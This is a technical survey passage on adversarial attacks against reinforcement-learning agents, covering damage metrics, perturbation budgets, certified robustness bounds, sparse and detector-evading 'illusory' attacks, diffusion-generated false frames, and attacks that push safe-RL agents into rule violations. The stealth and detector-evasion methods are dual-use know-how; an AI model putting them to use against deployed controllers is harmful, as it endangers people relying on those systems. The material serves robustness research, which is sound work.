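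The scale also matters for ranking victims. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues' strongest attack lowered one defended agent's return from 3,632 to 3,028 and another's from 6,157 to 4,806. The first agent is more robust in percentage terms, with a drop of 17% instead of 22%. But the second still earns almost 1,800 points more under attack, and most users would prefer it. An agent can have a small percentage drop even if it performs badly, and a robot that never moves has a drop of 0%.

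### Discounted attackers and undiscounted scores

Zhang et al. and Sun et al. define the optimal attack by discounted return but report undiscounted episode rewards. Korkmaz also defines a damaging perturbation by its effect on discounted return but reports raw game scores.

An attack can affect the discounted return and the undiscounted score very differently. Suppose an agent earns one point at each of 1,000 steps, and γ is 0.99. The first 230 steps then account for 90% of the discounted return. An attack that blocks all reward during only those steps lowers the discounted return by 90% but the score by 23%. An attack that blocks all reward after step 230 lowers the discounted return by 10% and the score by 77%.

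An attacker who can block reward at every step will do so under either measure. The difference between the measures matters when doing damage now prevents greater damage later, as in the two-state problem when "fall" comes after a long delay.

If the final score is what matters, the obvious remedy is to train the attacker with a discount factor closer to 1, though this tends to make learning harder. Reporting both the score and the discounted return would also help, since discounted return can distinguish attacks that produce the same score. For example, if two attacks each make a policy lose a Pong game 0–21, the discounted returns differ if the policy loses the points sooner under one of them.

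### What the error bars cover

Zhang et al. and Sun et al. follow each average with a standard deviation, which measures how much individual episodes vary. Korkmaz instead reports a standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is and shrinks as the number of runs grows. With ten runs, the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as the standard error. A TimePilot score that Korkmaz reports as 4,090 ± 348 would be 4,090 ± 1,100 if given with a standard deviation.

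An average can also hide what kind of damage an attack does. If one attack always leaves the agent with 500 points, and another leaves it with 1,000 half the time and 0 otherwise, both average 500. Mohan and colleagues' library can also report the conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. That is 500 for the first attack and 0 for the second.

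Neither kind of error bar in these papers measures how much the result depends on the victim. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by choosing the median of 21 agents. But they ranked the agents with weaker attacks and ran SA-RL only on the one they chose, so a different agent might have been the median under SA-RL. Their standard deviations cover 50 episodes of that single agent, so they don't measure how much a developer's next training run might differ.

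### Budgets in different units

A damage figure means little without the attacker's budget, which limits how much the attacker can change the policy's inputs. The most common budget limits the largest change to any single input at each step (the ℓ∞ norm). Others limit the square root of the summed squared changes (the ℓ2 norm), either at each step or over a whole episode.

A per-pixel limit also caps the total ℓ2 change over an episode, but an ℓ2 budget for the episode doesn't guarantee that each pixel stays within the per-pixel limit. An attacker who may change each of an Atari frame's 7,056 pixels by up to 0.001 can make changes with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.001 × √7,056, or 0.084, per frame and 0.84 over a 100-frame episode. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.84 for the episode could change a single pixel in one frame by 0.84, far more than the per-pixel limit allows.

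Even within one benchmark, the same number can stand for different budgets. Mohan and colleagues use the ℓ∞ norm for agents with discrete actions and the ℓ2 norm for agents with continuous ones. At a budget of 0.05, the attacker may change all eight of the DQN lander's inputs by 0.05 each, but an equal change to all eight of the SAC lander's inputs can be no larger than 0.018. Their results therefore don't show which lander is more robust to the same perturbations.

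None of these norms measures what a person would notice. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel can change many pixel values a lot while the picture looks almost the same. Korkmaz therefore uses a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to the original s and the altered picture ŝ:

$$\mathcal{P}(s,\hat{s})=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot\left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{s,hw}-\hat{y}^{\,l}_{\hat{s},hw}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

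Here $\hat{y}^{\,l}$ holds the network's normalised responses in layer l, which has height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, and $w_l$ is a set of fixed weights. In Pong, tilting the picture's perspective slightly had a distance of 0.014, while a conventional adversarial perturbation had a distance of 0.613. Both had an impact above 0.99. By this measure, the tilt achieves a similar impact with a much smaller change, although it would break any tight limit on how much each pixel can change. But LPIPS approximates human judgements of pictures, so it can't measure changes to joint angles or speeds, and it is relevant only if a person might be watching.

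### Guarantees against every attack

The return under any tested attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case return. Certification provides a lower limit by proving that no attack within a given budget can push the policy's return below some level. The true worst case lies between the two limits.

The older kind of certificate concerns single actions. *CROP*, a framework for agents trained by Q-learning, includes one of these. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, first smooth the victim's action values by averaging them over many copies of the observation with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Smoothing stops the values from changing abruptly between neighbouring observations. If all values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and $\tilde{Q}_1$ and $\tilde{Q}_2$ are the two highest smoothed values, then the action cannot change as long as the perturbation's ℓ2 size is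 at most

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\tilde{Q}_1-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\tilde{Q}_2-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Take values between 0 and 10 and σ = 0.1. If the best two actions are worth 8 and 5, the radius r is 0.042. If they are worth 8 and 7.9, it is only 0.0018. The certificate is therefore weakest where a change of action would cost the agent almost nothing, which is the same weakness that the misclassification objective has as a measure of attacks.

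Wu and colleagues summarise an episode by the certified ratio, the share of steps whose radius is at least a given size. If every step meets that threshold and the environment is deterministic, the return can't change. But Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that one failed step can make such a guarantee on the total reward useless. In Pong, the agent's actions hardly matter while the ball is flying away from it, yet a missing certificate at that moment still invalidates the guarantee.

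They certify the total reward directly and let single actions change. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before acting, in use as well as in training. Suppose that it then succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it, and that the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of B for the whole episode. Its probability of success under any such attack is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

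Kumar and colleagues tested this on a version of Pong that ends after one point, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the noisy agent wins 90% of these rounds without an attack, the lower bound on its win rate against an attacker with B = σ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 1) = Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%. With B = 2σ, the bound is 24%.

Intuitively, if an attacker shifts an observation by much less than the noise does, the agent sees nearly the same range of inputs as before. The proof is harder than for images because an attacker can watch how the noise has affected the game so far and adapt. Kumar and colleagues show that such an attacker still cannot exceed the bound obtained by using the whole budget on one input at the first step. They also construct a task in which an attack reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can tighten it without assuming something about the task or the policy.

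For rewards other than 0 and 1, the same bound applies to the probability of reaching each score. Suppose an agent scores 0, 10 or 20, reaching at least 10 in 95% of episodes and 20 in 60%. Its average score is 10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.60 = 15.5. With B = σ/2, the two probabilities can't fall below 87% and 40%, so the average can't fall below about 12.8. The defender has to estimate these probabilities by running the agent, and Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence. They certified undiscounted reward, so their guarantee applies to the score that papers normally report.

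In one-round Pong and CartPole, the certified minimum score for smoothed agents was higher than the score undefended agents achieved under attack. But the bound weakens quickly in long episodes if the attacker gets a new budget at every step. Over H steps, a budget of ε per step adds up to a total of ε√H. If that total equals σ in a round of 100 steps, it equals 4σ in a game of 1,600 steps, and the guaranteed win rate for an agent that wins 90% of the time without an attack falls from 61% to 0.3%. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong.

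*CROP* also bounds total reward, in three ways. The first bounds the average by limiting how steeply the smoothed return can change. For an agent with a 90% success rate and ε√H = σ, it guarantees a success rate of only about 10% under attack, while policy smoothing guarantees 61%. The second bounds a percentile: in the same case, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. The third works in deterministic environments and uses the action radii to list every action that an attacker could cause at each step. It then follows all the resulting paths and takes the lowest return. In some of Wu and colleagues' tests, this bound exactly matched the return under a PGD attack, so it was the true worst case for that smoothed policy and budget. However, the number of paths can grow very large, and in Pong the search gave useful bounds only for small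 budgets.

Later methods try to raise these guarantees. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces *ReCePS*, which turns the search for the worst case into a convex optimisation problem. Its bounds were tighter than the earlier baseline's at larger budgets, especially in Freeway, but the advantage shrank as the noise grew. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) instead train the agent to keep a large certified radius as well as earn reward. Their method achieved up to twice the certified return of their baselines. They also note that certified return tends to drop rapidly to zero as the permitted perturbation grows.

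A certificate covers only the policy smoothed with noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing with σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate to about 65% when there was no attack. The study therefore recommends deploying the policy without the noise and using the certificate as a check on how smoothly the policy behaves. This is a reasonable trade-off, but it leaves the deployed policy without a guarantee.

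Most of these certificates concern the average return, which can be the wrong quantity when rare disasters matter. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend *ReCePS* to an exponential utility of the return X:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right],\qquad\beta<0$$

A more negative β gives bad episodes more weight. With β = −0.01, an agent that always gets 500 has a utility of 500, while one that gets 0 or 1,000 with equal probability has a utility of about 69. Li and colleagues also trained agents to maximise this kind of utility. Moderate risk aversion in training generally raised the certified bound, even when they certified the ordinary average. Too much made the policies so cautious that the bound fell again.

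## What if the attacker must act rarely or unnoticed?

Most of the attacks so far may alter every observation in an episode, as long as each change is small, but a real attacker may have less freedom. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, point out that limited communication with the target may rule out an attack at every step. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add that constant interference is easier to detect. An attacker may therefore have to attack at only a few steps, or use perturbations that a watchful victim wouldn't notice, and either limit can change which attack is best.

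### When a wrong action is expensive

In Pong, a wrong move is costly mainly when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Suppose the attacker alters only one observation, at step t, and thereby switches the victim's action from $a^{+}$ to $a'$. From the start of the episode, this lowers the expected discounted return by

$$\gamma^{t}\left[Q^{\pi}(s_t,a^{+})-Q^{\pi}(s_t,a')\right]$$

The victim's own action values are exactly right here, because an attacker with a single attack really does leave the victim alone afterwards.

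With k attacks available, the attacker also has to decide when to spend them. The merged decision process of Zhang and colleagues still works if the attacker adds the number of remaining attacks to the state. The victim's value under the best such attack is the lower of two options:

$$\tilde{V}_k(s)=\min\left\{\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\tilde{Q}_k(s,a),\ \min_{\tilde{s}\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde{s})\,\tilde{Q}_{k-1}(s,a)\right\}$$

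Here $\tilde{Q}_k(s,a)$ is the value of taking action a when the attacker has k attacks left afterwards, and $\tilde{Q}_0$ is the ordinary $Q^{\pi}$. The first option is to wait and the second is to attack now.

In the earlier two-state problem, the strongest attack causes E in state 1 and "fall" in state 2, for a return of −13. If the attacker can act only once and causes E, the victim then crosses safely and still gets 8.6. Causing D instead lowers the return to 2, so the best one-step attack isn't the first step of the best two-step attack.

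### Four rules for choosing the moment

Solving that equation is as hard as any other planning problem, so attackers usually score each state with a simple rule and attack when the score passes a threshold.

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) use the value function to time the attack, perturbing an observation only if the estimated value of the state is high enough. They found that perturbing a fraction of the frames was enough for a successful attack, and that this worked better than perturbing frames about as often without using the value function. A high value means that the agent has a lot of return to lose, but its next action may have little effect on whether it loses that return.

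Lin and colleagues instead look at how strongly the policy prefers its best action to its worst:

$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s)$$

Qu and colleagues use the entropy of the action probabilities, divided by its largest possible value for m actions:

$$\zeta(s)=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The attacker strikes when ζ is low, that is, when the policy is confident. In Pong, the ball tends to be close to the paddle when ζ is low.

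A fourth rule is to attack when the gap between the highest and lowest action values is among the largest seen so far in the episode. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*.

The rules can disagree. Suppose that episodes of the two-state problem can start in either state and that the attacker may strike in only one of them. With γ = 0.9 and probabilities from a softmax of the action values, the scores are:

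| Rule | State 1 | State 2 | Where to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| State value | 10 | 4 | State 1 |
| Preference gap | 0.80 | 0.73 | State 1 |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.53 | State 1 |
| Action-value gap | 8 | 24 | State 2 |

If the attacker can force any action, state 2 is the better target, because "fall" loses the victim 24 points and the worst action in state 1 loses only 8. The preference gap and the entropy don't capture this difference because they depend only on the policy's action probabilities, which can be the same whether a mistake would lose 8 points or 24. The action-value gap can also pick the wrong state. If the attacker's budget only allows a switch to the second-best action, the loss is 1.4 points in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so state 1 is the better target.

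### How much a few steps can do

Qu and colleagues attacked agents trained by four algorithms in six Atari games. The attacker could query the policy but couldn't see inside the network. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best candidates, searched for a few pixels to change so that another action would become more probable than the preferred one. The objective was therefore misclassification. The attacker could change each chosen pixel to any shade of grey.

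The most striking result comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Altering a single pixel in an average of six frames reduced the DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7, a drop of 94%. Qu and colleagues report an average game length of 535 frames, so the attacker altered about 1% of them. Breakout is unusually vulnerable to this kind of attack, though. The player loses one of five lives with each missed ball, so six well-timed errors are enough to end a game.

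The choice of rule also affects how robust an agent appears. In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN agents kept their scores until the entropy threshold was close to its maximum. Qu and colleagues think this is because the rule picked very few frames to attack for these agents, whose "probabilities" come from applying a softmax to action values. A tester could mistake the steady scores for robustness.

Attacking rarely weakens SHIFT, an attack by Sun, Liu and colleagues, much more in some tasks than in others. The results below are for SHIFT-O, a version that replaces only some of the victim's images with false but realistic ones. The victims are undefended DQN agents, and the scores are averages over ten runs. AirSim is a driving simulator and Doom is a shooting game.

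| Task | No attack | 25% of steps | Every step | Share of the full loss from 25% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −20.8 | −21 | 100% |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 160 | 0 | 99% |
| BankHeist | 680 | 50 | 0 | 93% |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 20.8 | 9.8 | 64% |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.6 | 1.2 | 44% |
| Doom | 75.4 | 55.0 | −354 | 5% |

An attacker restricted to a quarter of the steps does almost as much damage in Pong as an unrestricted one. The same restriction removes nearly all of the damage in Doom, probably because an agent that receives unaltered observations most of the time can recover from its mistakes.

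None of these results isolates timing, since SHIFT-O makes more changes when it attacks every step. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a second policy to decide, in each state, whether to keep the victim's action or replace it with a random one. It learned to minimise the victim's return while keeping the number of replacements between two limits. They compared its replacements with the same number made at random moments, in three simulated sports contests and three driving tasks.

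| Task | Failure rate, no interference | Random moments | Chosen moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo wrestling | 65% | 68% | 88% |
| Running past a blocker | 52% | 57% | 79% |
| Penalty kicks | 48% | 51% | 83% |
| Highway merge | 43% | 47% | 72% |
| Highway exit | 39% | 45% | 70% |
| Highway cut-in | 41% | 46% | 68% |

Random wrong actions raised the failure rate by 3 to 6 percentage points when their timing was also random and by 23 to 35 points when the attacker chose the timing, so the difference comes from when the actions happened.

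This tested only the timing method, not the full attack. In the full attack, the attacker controls another agent in the same environment, such as the opposing wrestler, and can't tamper with the victim's observations or actions. A large language model, GPT-4o, writes candidate reward functions for this agent and helps choose among them after each round of training. It doesn't select the critical states. Extra training focused on those states raised the attack's success rate by another 3 to 7 points.

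*STAR*, another selective attack from 2025, perturbs the observation at every step but concentrates the change on the numbers that matter most, such as particular joint angles (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A learned mask sets how much of the perturbation budget each number gets, and the gradient sets the direction of the change. The mask is trained on the negative of the victim's reward, plus a term that encourages more focused perturbations.

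On two simulated four-legged robots, *STAR* cut the average reward per step by 33.9% for Aliengo and 45.4% for ANYmal, compared with 28.4% and 38.2% for the best rival. All the serious rivals were gradient attacks borrowed from image recognition. The comparison left out SA-RL and PA-AD, so *STAR*'s advantage could come from learning on reward rather than from the selection. Reward per step also understates the damage, because it leaves out the reward the robot would have earned after a fall. ANYmal's falls rose from about one in 4,000 control steps to one in 134.

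Zhang, Duan and colleagues also derive two conditions for a successful attack and use them to motivate the design. Both conditions involve the sum, over all actions, of the changes in the victim's action probabilities. That sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the attack, so the conditions as printed can't be used to distinguish good attacks from bad ones.

### What a victim could notice

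*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) argues that limiting the size of each perturbation, which is meant to keep the attack hidden, often fails to do so. When an agent swings a pendulum, for example, the current angle, speed and motor force determine the next angle. If an attacker shifts each reading separately, the sequence of readings no longer obeys the laws of motion, and a victim that has learned those laws can notice this even if every shift is tiny. In a noisy environment, one small mismatch could be chance, but a long run of them is suspicious.

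Their remedy, from the attacker's side, is to constrain the whole trajectory. Let ρ be the probability distribution over everything the victim observes and does in an episode without an attack, and let $\rho_{\nu}$ be the same distribution under attacker ν. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\text{return}\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\nu}\right)\le\kappa$$

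where κ is the detectability threshold. (Franzmeyer and colleagues write it as ε, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) The attacker now needs a memory, because whether an observation looks plausible depends on what the victim has already seen. The memoryless attacker that is optimal in an SA-MDP may no longer be enough.

The divergence limits what any detector can achieve. If a detector raises false alarms in a share α of normal episodes and catches a share p of attacked ones, then

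$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\nu}\right)$$

With a 3% false alarm rate and a divergence of 0.1, a detector can catch at most 17% of attacked episodes. But divergences add up over independent episodes, so judging ten episodes together gives a total divergence of 1 and raises the limit to 69%. If the divergence is zero, p equals α, so the alarm is equally likely with or without an attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

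Their smallest example has one step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the victim picks one of two actions. Without an attack, its expected return is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state lowers this to 0, but the victim then sees A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. A perfect illusory attacker always lies in state A and lies half the time in state B. The victim still sees A in one third of episodes, so it cannot detect the attack, but its expected return is 1/6 instead of 0. Each lie replaces one state with the other, which is the largest perturbation possible in this environment.

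In larger environments, the attacker starts the perfect version by mirroring the victim's first observation, so that, for example, a pole leaning right appears to lean left. The attacker then runs a simulator from that false state, feeds it the victim's actions and shows the victim the simulated observations. The victim therefore controls the simulated pole while the real one falls over. This attack requires symmetric starting states and a simulator of the environment.

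The general version trains the attacker with reinforcement learning. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's reward, minus a penalty for observations that differ from the simulator's predictions based on the previous observation and action. The penalty grows whenever the average mismatch is above the threshold.

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared both versions with SA-RL. The victim had a detector trained on normal episodes and tuned to a false alarm rate of about 3%. Each cell gives the victim's average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged.

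| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Learned illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

The learned illusory attack removed almost as much reward as SA-RL in CartPole and about two thirds as much or slightly more in the other three tasks, while the detector hardly ever flagged it. In Pendulum, the perfect attack did more damage than the learned one despite its stricter limit on detection, probably because its perturbation budget was five times larger.

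CartPole is also the clearest example of a small attack being detected. With a quarter of the budget used in the table, a one-step attack left the victim with 485 of its 500 points, but the detector still flagged 87% of the episodes.

To test whether people notice the attacks, Franzmeyer and colleagues showed ten graduate students short videos of a normal pendulum and CartPole, then asked them whether each of 42 clips showed the same system. The students rejected 81% of the clips under SA-RL, 83% under the one-step attack and 32% under the illusory attack. But they also rejected 34% of the normal clips, so they weren't very good at the task. With 120 judgements each for the normal and illusory clips, a difference well above ten percentage points would probably have shown up, but a smaller one could have been missed. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long.

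This also assumes that the victim doesn't see its reward during deployment. If it did, a sudden run of low rewards would reveal the attack, so an attacker might have to keep the reward high to avoid suspicion.

### Changing what the picture shows

Illusory attacks need a good simulator, and Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that they don't scale to images. SHIFT replaces the simulator with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The model first learns to predict the next frame of a game from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, three things influence each false frame:

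- The recent history makes the frame a plausible continuation.
- The gradient of $Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(\tilde{s}))$ pushes it towards something that makes the victim choose an action with a low value in the true state.
- A second network, trained to reproduce normal frames, corrects details that look unrealistic.

SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I can change what an observation shows, which an attack limited to a small ε rarely can. Faint noise added to a street scene leaves the pedestrians in place, but SHIFT-O, which continues the true history, can remove them. SHIFT-I continues the false history the victim has already seen, and can show the car past the crossing before it has reached it.

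This matters most against defences that clean up observations. One of these, DP-DQN, uses its own diffusion model to remove perturbations before a cautious policy acts. Such a model can strip out noise, but it has no reason to correct a clean picture of a different situation. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested several attacks against it in Freeway, where an undefended agent normally scores 34.1:

| Attack | Reward | Actions changed | Perceptual distance (LPIPS) |
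|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD, ε = 1/255 | 30.8 | 6.5% | 0.0027 |
| PA-AD, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 0.2368 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.0351 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.0008 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.0175 |

PA-AD plans ahead and has the theoretically correct objective, while SHIFT only looks for a low action value at the current step. SHIFT lowered the reward far more because it searches a different set of observations. An attack that is optimal within a small limit on pixel changes can therefore be much weaker than one that exceeds the limit and considers only the current step, even when the second attack's images look closer to the originals. The rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O but did less damage.

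Sun, Liu and colleagues write that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers reward by more than half in various environments. In Freeway, however, SHIFT-O lowered the score by only 35% against DMBP, another defence based on a diffusion model.

SHIFT-I also shows that these attackers are far from optimal. An optimal attacker would never do worse with more chances to steer, but SHIFT-I cut the undefended Freeway agent's score to 12.2 when it steered every false frame towards low action values, and to 6.2 when it steered only a quarter of them. It showed the agent false frames throughout in both cases, so this isn't a sparse attack in the usual sense.

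The evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect is weaker. Two detectors that measure how much the picture changes between consecutive frames missed both versions. But they also missed the rotation and PA-AD at ε = 1/255, so they weren't very hard to evade. A third detector, built to recognise images from diffusion models, flagged 98% of ordinary generated frames in Pong but only 3% of those from SHIFT-O. It hadn't been trained on SHIFT frames, so a defender who knew about the attack could probably do better.

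A better detector could exploit a weakness in each version. With SHIFT-O, a pedestrian can vanish between frames. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but a single true frame is enough to expose it. Sun, Liu and colleagues conclude that no current attack simultaneously changes the meaning of an image, fits the history and stays close to the true state.

### How much an alarm has to prevent

Whether an attacker should accept a smaller loss of return in exchange for stealth depends on what happens after an alarm. Franzmeyer and colleagues count the damage in every flagged episode as zero, which brings SA-RL's average damage close to zero in all four tasks. Suppose instead that an alarm prevents a fraction f of the damage. An attack that removes L points and triggers the alarm with probability p then removes, on average,

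$$L\,(1-fp)$$

By the figures from their experiments, the learned illusory attack overtakes SA-RL once f exceeds about 0.31 in Hopper, 0.33 in HalfCheetah and 0.35 in Pendulum. In CartPole the threshold is below 0.01, because staying undetected weakens the attack so little there. But SA-RL ends a CartPole episode after about nine steps, so an alarm has hardly any time to prevent damage.

The largest loss of return that an unconstrained attacker can cause is therefore a reasonable guide to the threat against a controller with no detector, or with one that reacts too late. It is a poor guide if an alarm triggers a safe fallback and the strongest attack relies on observations that the environment would never produce. It is also a poor guide to rare attacks on tasks like Doom, where the damage depends on misleading the agent almost continuously. A developer who ranked Pong and Doom by the damage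 from a full attack would learn very little about what an attacker could do by acting on a quarter of the steps.

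## Can an attack do harm without lowering return?

An attack can do harm without lowering return, and a developer who ranked attacks by lost return would judge such an attack harmless. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked a simulated car that earns reward for driving fast but has to obey a speed limit and stay in its corridor. When they slightly altered what the car observed, its reward rose by 11%, but it broke its safety rules in about 184 of 200 steps instead of almost never.

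### Reward and cost as separate signals

The car gets two signals. The reward measures progress on the task, and a separate cost counts violations of the safety rules. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* describes constrained reinforcement learning in the same way: the agent maximises reward as usual, but it must also keep one or more cost functions in check. If κ is the limit on cost, the agent's problem is

$$\max_{\pi}V_r^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}\le\kappa$$

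where $V_r^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted return and $V_c^{\pi}$ is the same sum for costs. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a single episode may exceed it.

Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 moves. On each move it can stop, which earns 0, drive at a moderate pace, which earns 6, or speed, which earns 10 and has a cost of 1. The limit on expected total cost is 5, and γ is 1. A robot that never speeds earns 600. The best safe policy speeds with probability 0.05 on each move, so its expected total cost equals the limit, and it earns 95 × 6 + 5 × 10 = 620 on average.

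An attacker who can force any action and wants the lowest return will make the robot stop, so both the return and the cost are 0. An attacker who wants the robot to break the speed limit will make it speed at every step, which produces a cost of 100 and raises the return to 1,000.

### Tempting policies

Liu and colleagues call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than π*, the best safe policy. Every tempting policy breaks the safety limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than π*.

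So an attacker who wants violations can look for reward instead. If ν is the attack and π∘ν is the victim's behaviour under it, the maximum-reward attack is

$$\nu_{\mathrm{MR}}=\arg\max_{\nu}V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}$$

If the victim follows the best safe policy and this attack raises its reward at all, the result is a tempting policy, which breaks the cost limit. The attacker doesn't need to know the limit. The maximum-cost attack is more direct because it maximizes $V_c$ instead of $V_r$.

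Liu and colleagues also show why it is easy to push the best safe policy over the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 5, the best safe policy has an average cost of 1, and a tempting policy, which earns more, has an average cost of 21. An agent could choose between them at random before each episode, following the tempting policy 20% of the time. Its average cost would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5, which is within the limit, and it would earn more than the supposedly best policy, which therefore wasn't the best. If agents can mix policies like this, the best safe policy always has an average cost exactly at the limit, as the delivery robot's does.

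The guarantee for the maximum-reward attack holds only if the victim is already the best safe policy. A more cautious victim can earn more under the attack without breaking any rule. One of the cars that Liu and colleagues trained to resist attacks earned 498 without an attack and 552 under the maximum-reward attack, and its cost stayed at practically zero.

### Three robots, two tasks, five attackers

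Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In the Run task, the robot earns reward for progress towards a distant target and incurs cost if it leaves a corridor or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for moving clockwise around a circle, parts of which lie outside the permitted zone. They trained the victims with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that penalises cost and adjusts the penalty during training according to how much cost the agent incurs. The cost limit was 5 per episode.

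In practice, both new attacks work one step at a time. The maximum-reward attacker reverses Wang's objective by looking for the allowed observation with the highest expected action value instead of the lowest. The maximum-cost attacker does the same with a critic for cost. The other three attacks were random noise, maximal action difference, and an adaptive version of it that acts only in the 10% of states with the highest estimated future cost. Each cell below gives average reward, then average cost, for undefended victims over 50 episodes for each of five training runs.

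| Task | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Adaptive version | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 553 / 16.7 | 501 / 0.0 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 347 / 20.5 | 351 / 48.3 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 700 / 2.2 | 692 / 7.1 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
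| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 404 / 29.6 | 181 / 4.9 | 407 / 21.9 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 659 / 14.3 | 265 / 42.0 | 635 / 29.0 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 184 / 4.9 | 178 / 4.9 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

The maximum-reward attack pushed the average cost far above the limit in all six tasks, and in four of them the victim's reward held steady or rose. Even random noise can do harm with little loss of return. On Car-Run, it produced a cost of 17 and reduced the reward by less than 2%.

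On Ant-Run, the maximum-reward attack caused almost twice as much cost as the attack designed to maximise cost. No attack could cause more cost than a perfect maximum-cost attack, so the one-step search or the cost critic must have fallen short. The cost critic is probably harder to train, because a well-trained agent rarely breaks a rule and so provides few examples. Liu and colleagues say that the results depend heavily on how well the two critics have learned.

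The pattern also appears in agents trained with methods other than PPO-Lagrangian, although its size varies a lot. On Car-Run, the maximum-reward attack raised the reward of agents trained with FOCOPS from 509 to 540 and their cost from 0 to 25. For agents trained with CVPO, the reward rose only from 530 to 534 and the cost reached 14.

### An attack that does minimise reward

On Car-Run, the maximal action difference attack lowered the car's reward to 501, and the car committed almost no violations, fewer than under random noise of the same size. Liu and colleagues suggest that losing reward may keep an agent away from danger. This is plausible in a Run task, because a car that keeps steering and accelerating wrongly makes slow progress, and a slow car can't break the speed limit. But the explanation doesn't apply to Drone-Run, where the same attack produced a cost of 48 without lowering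 the reward.

This attack is a poor test of the claim about return anyway, because it ignores reward. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues also report an attack that does minimise reward, for four of the six tasks:

| Task | Minimum reward | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 497 / 0.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 265 / 0.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 498 / 0.0 | 714 / 120.7 |
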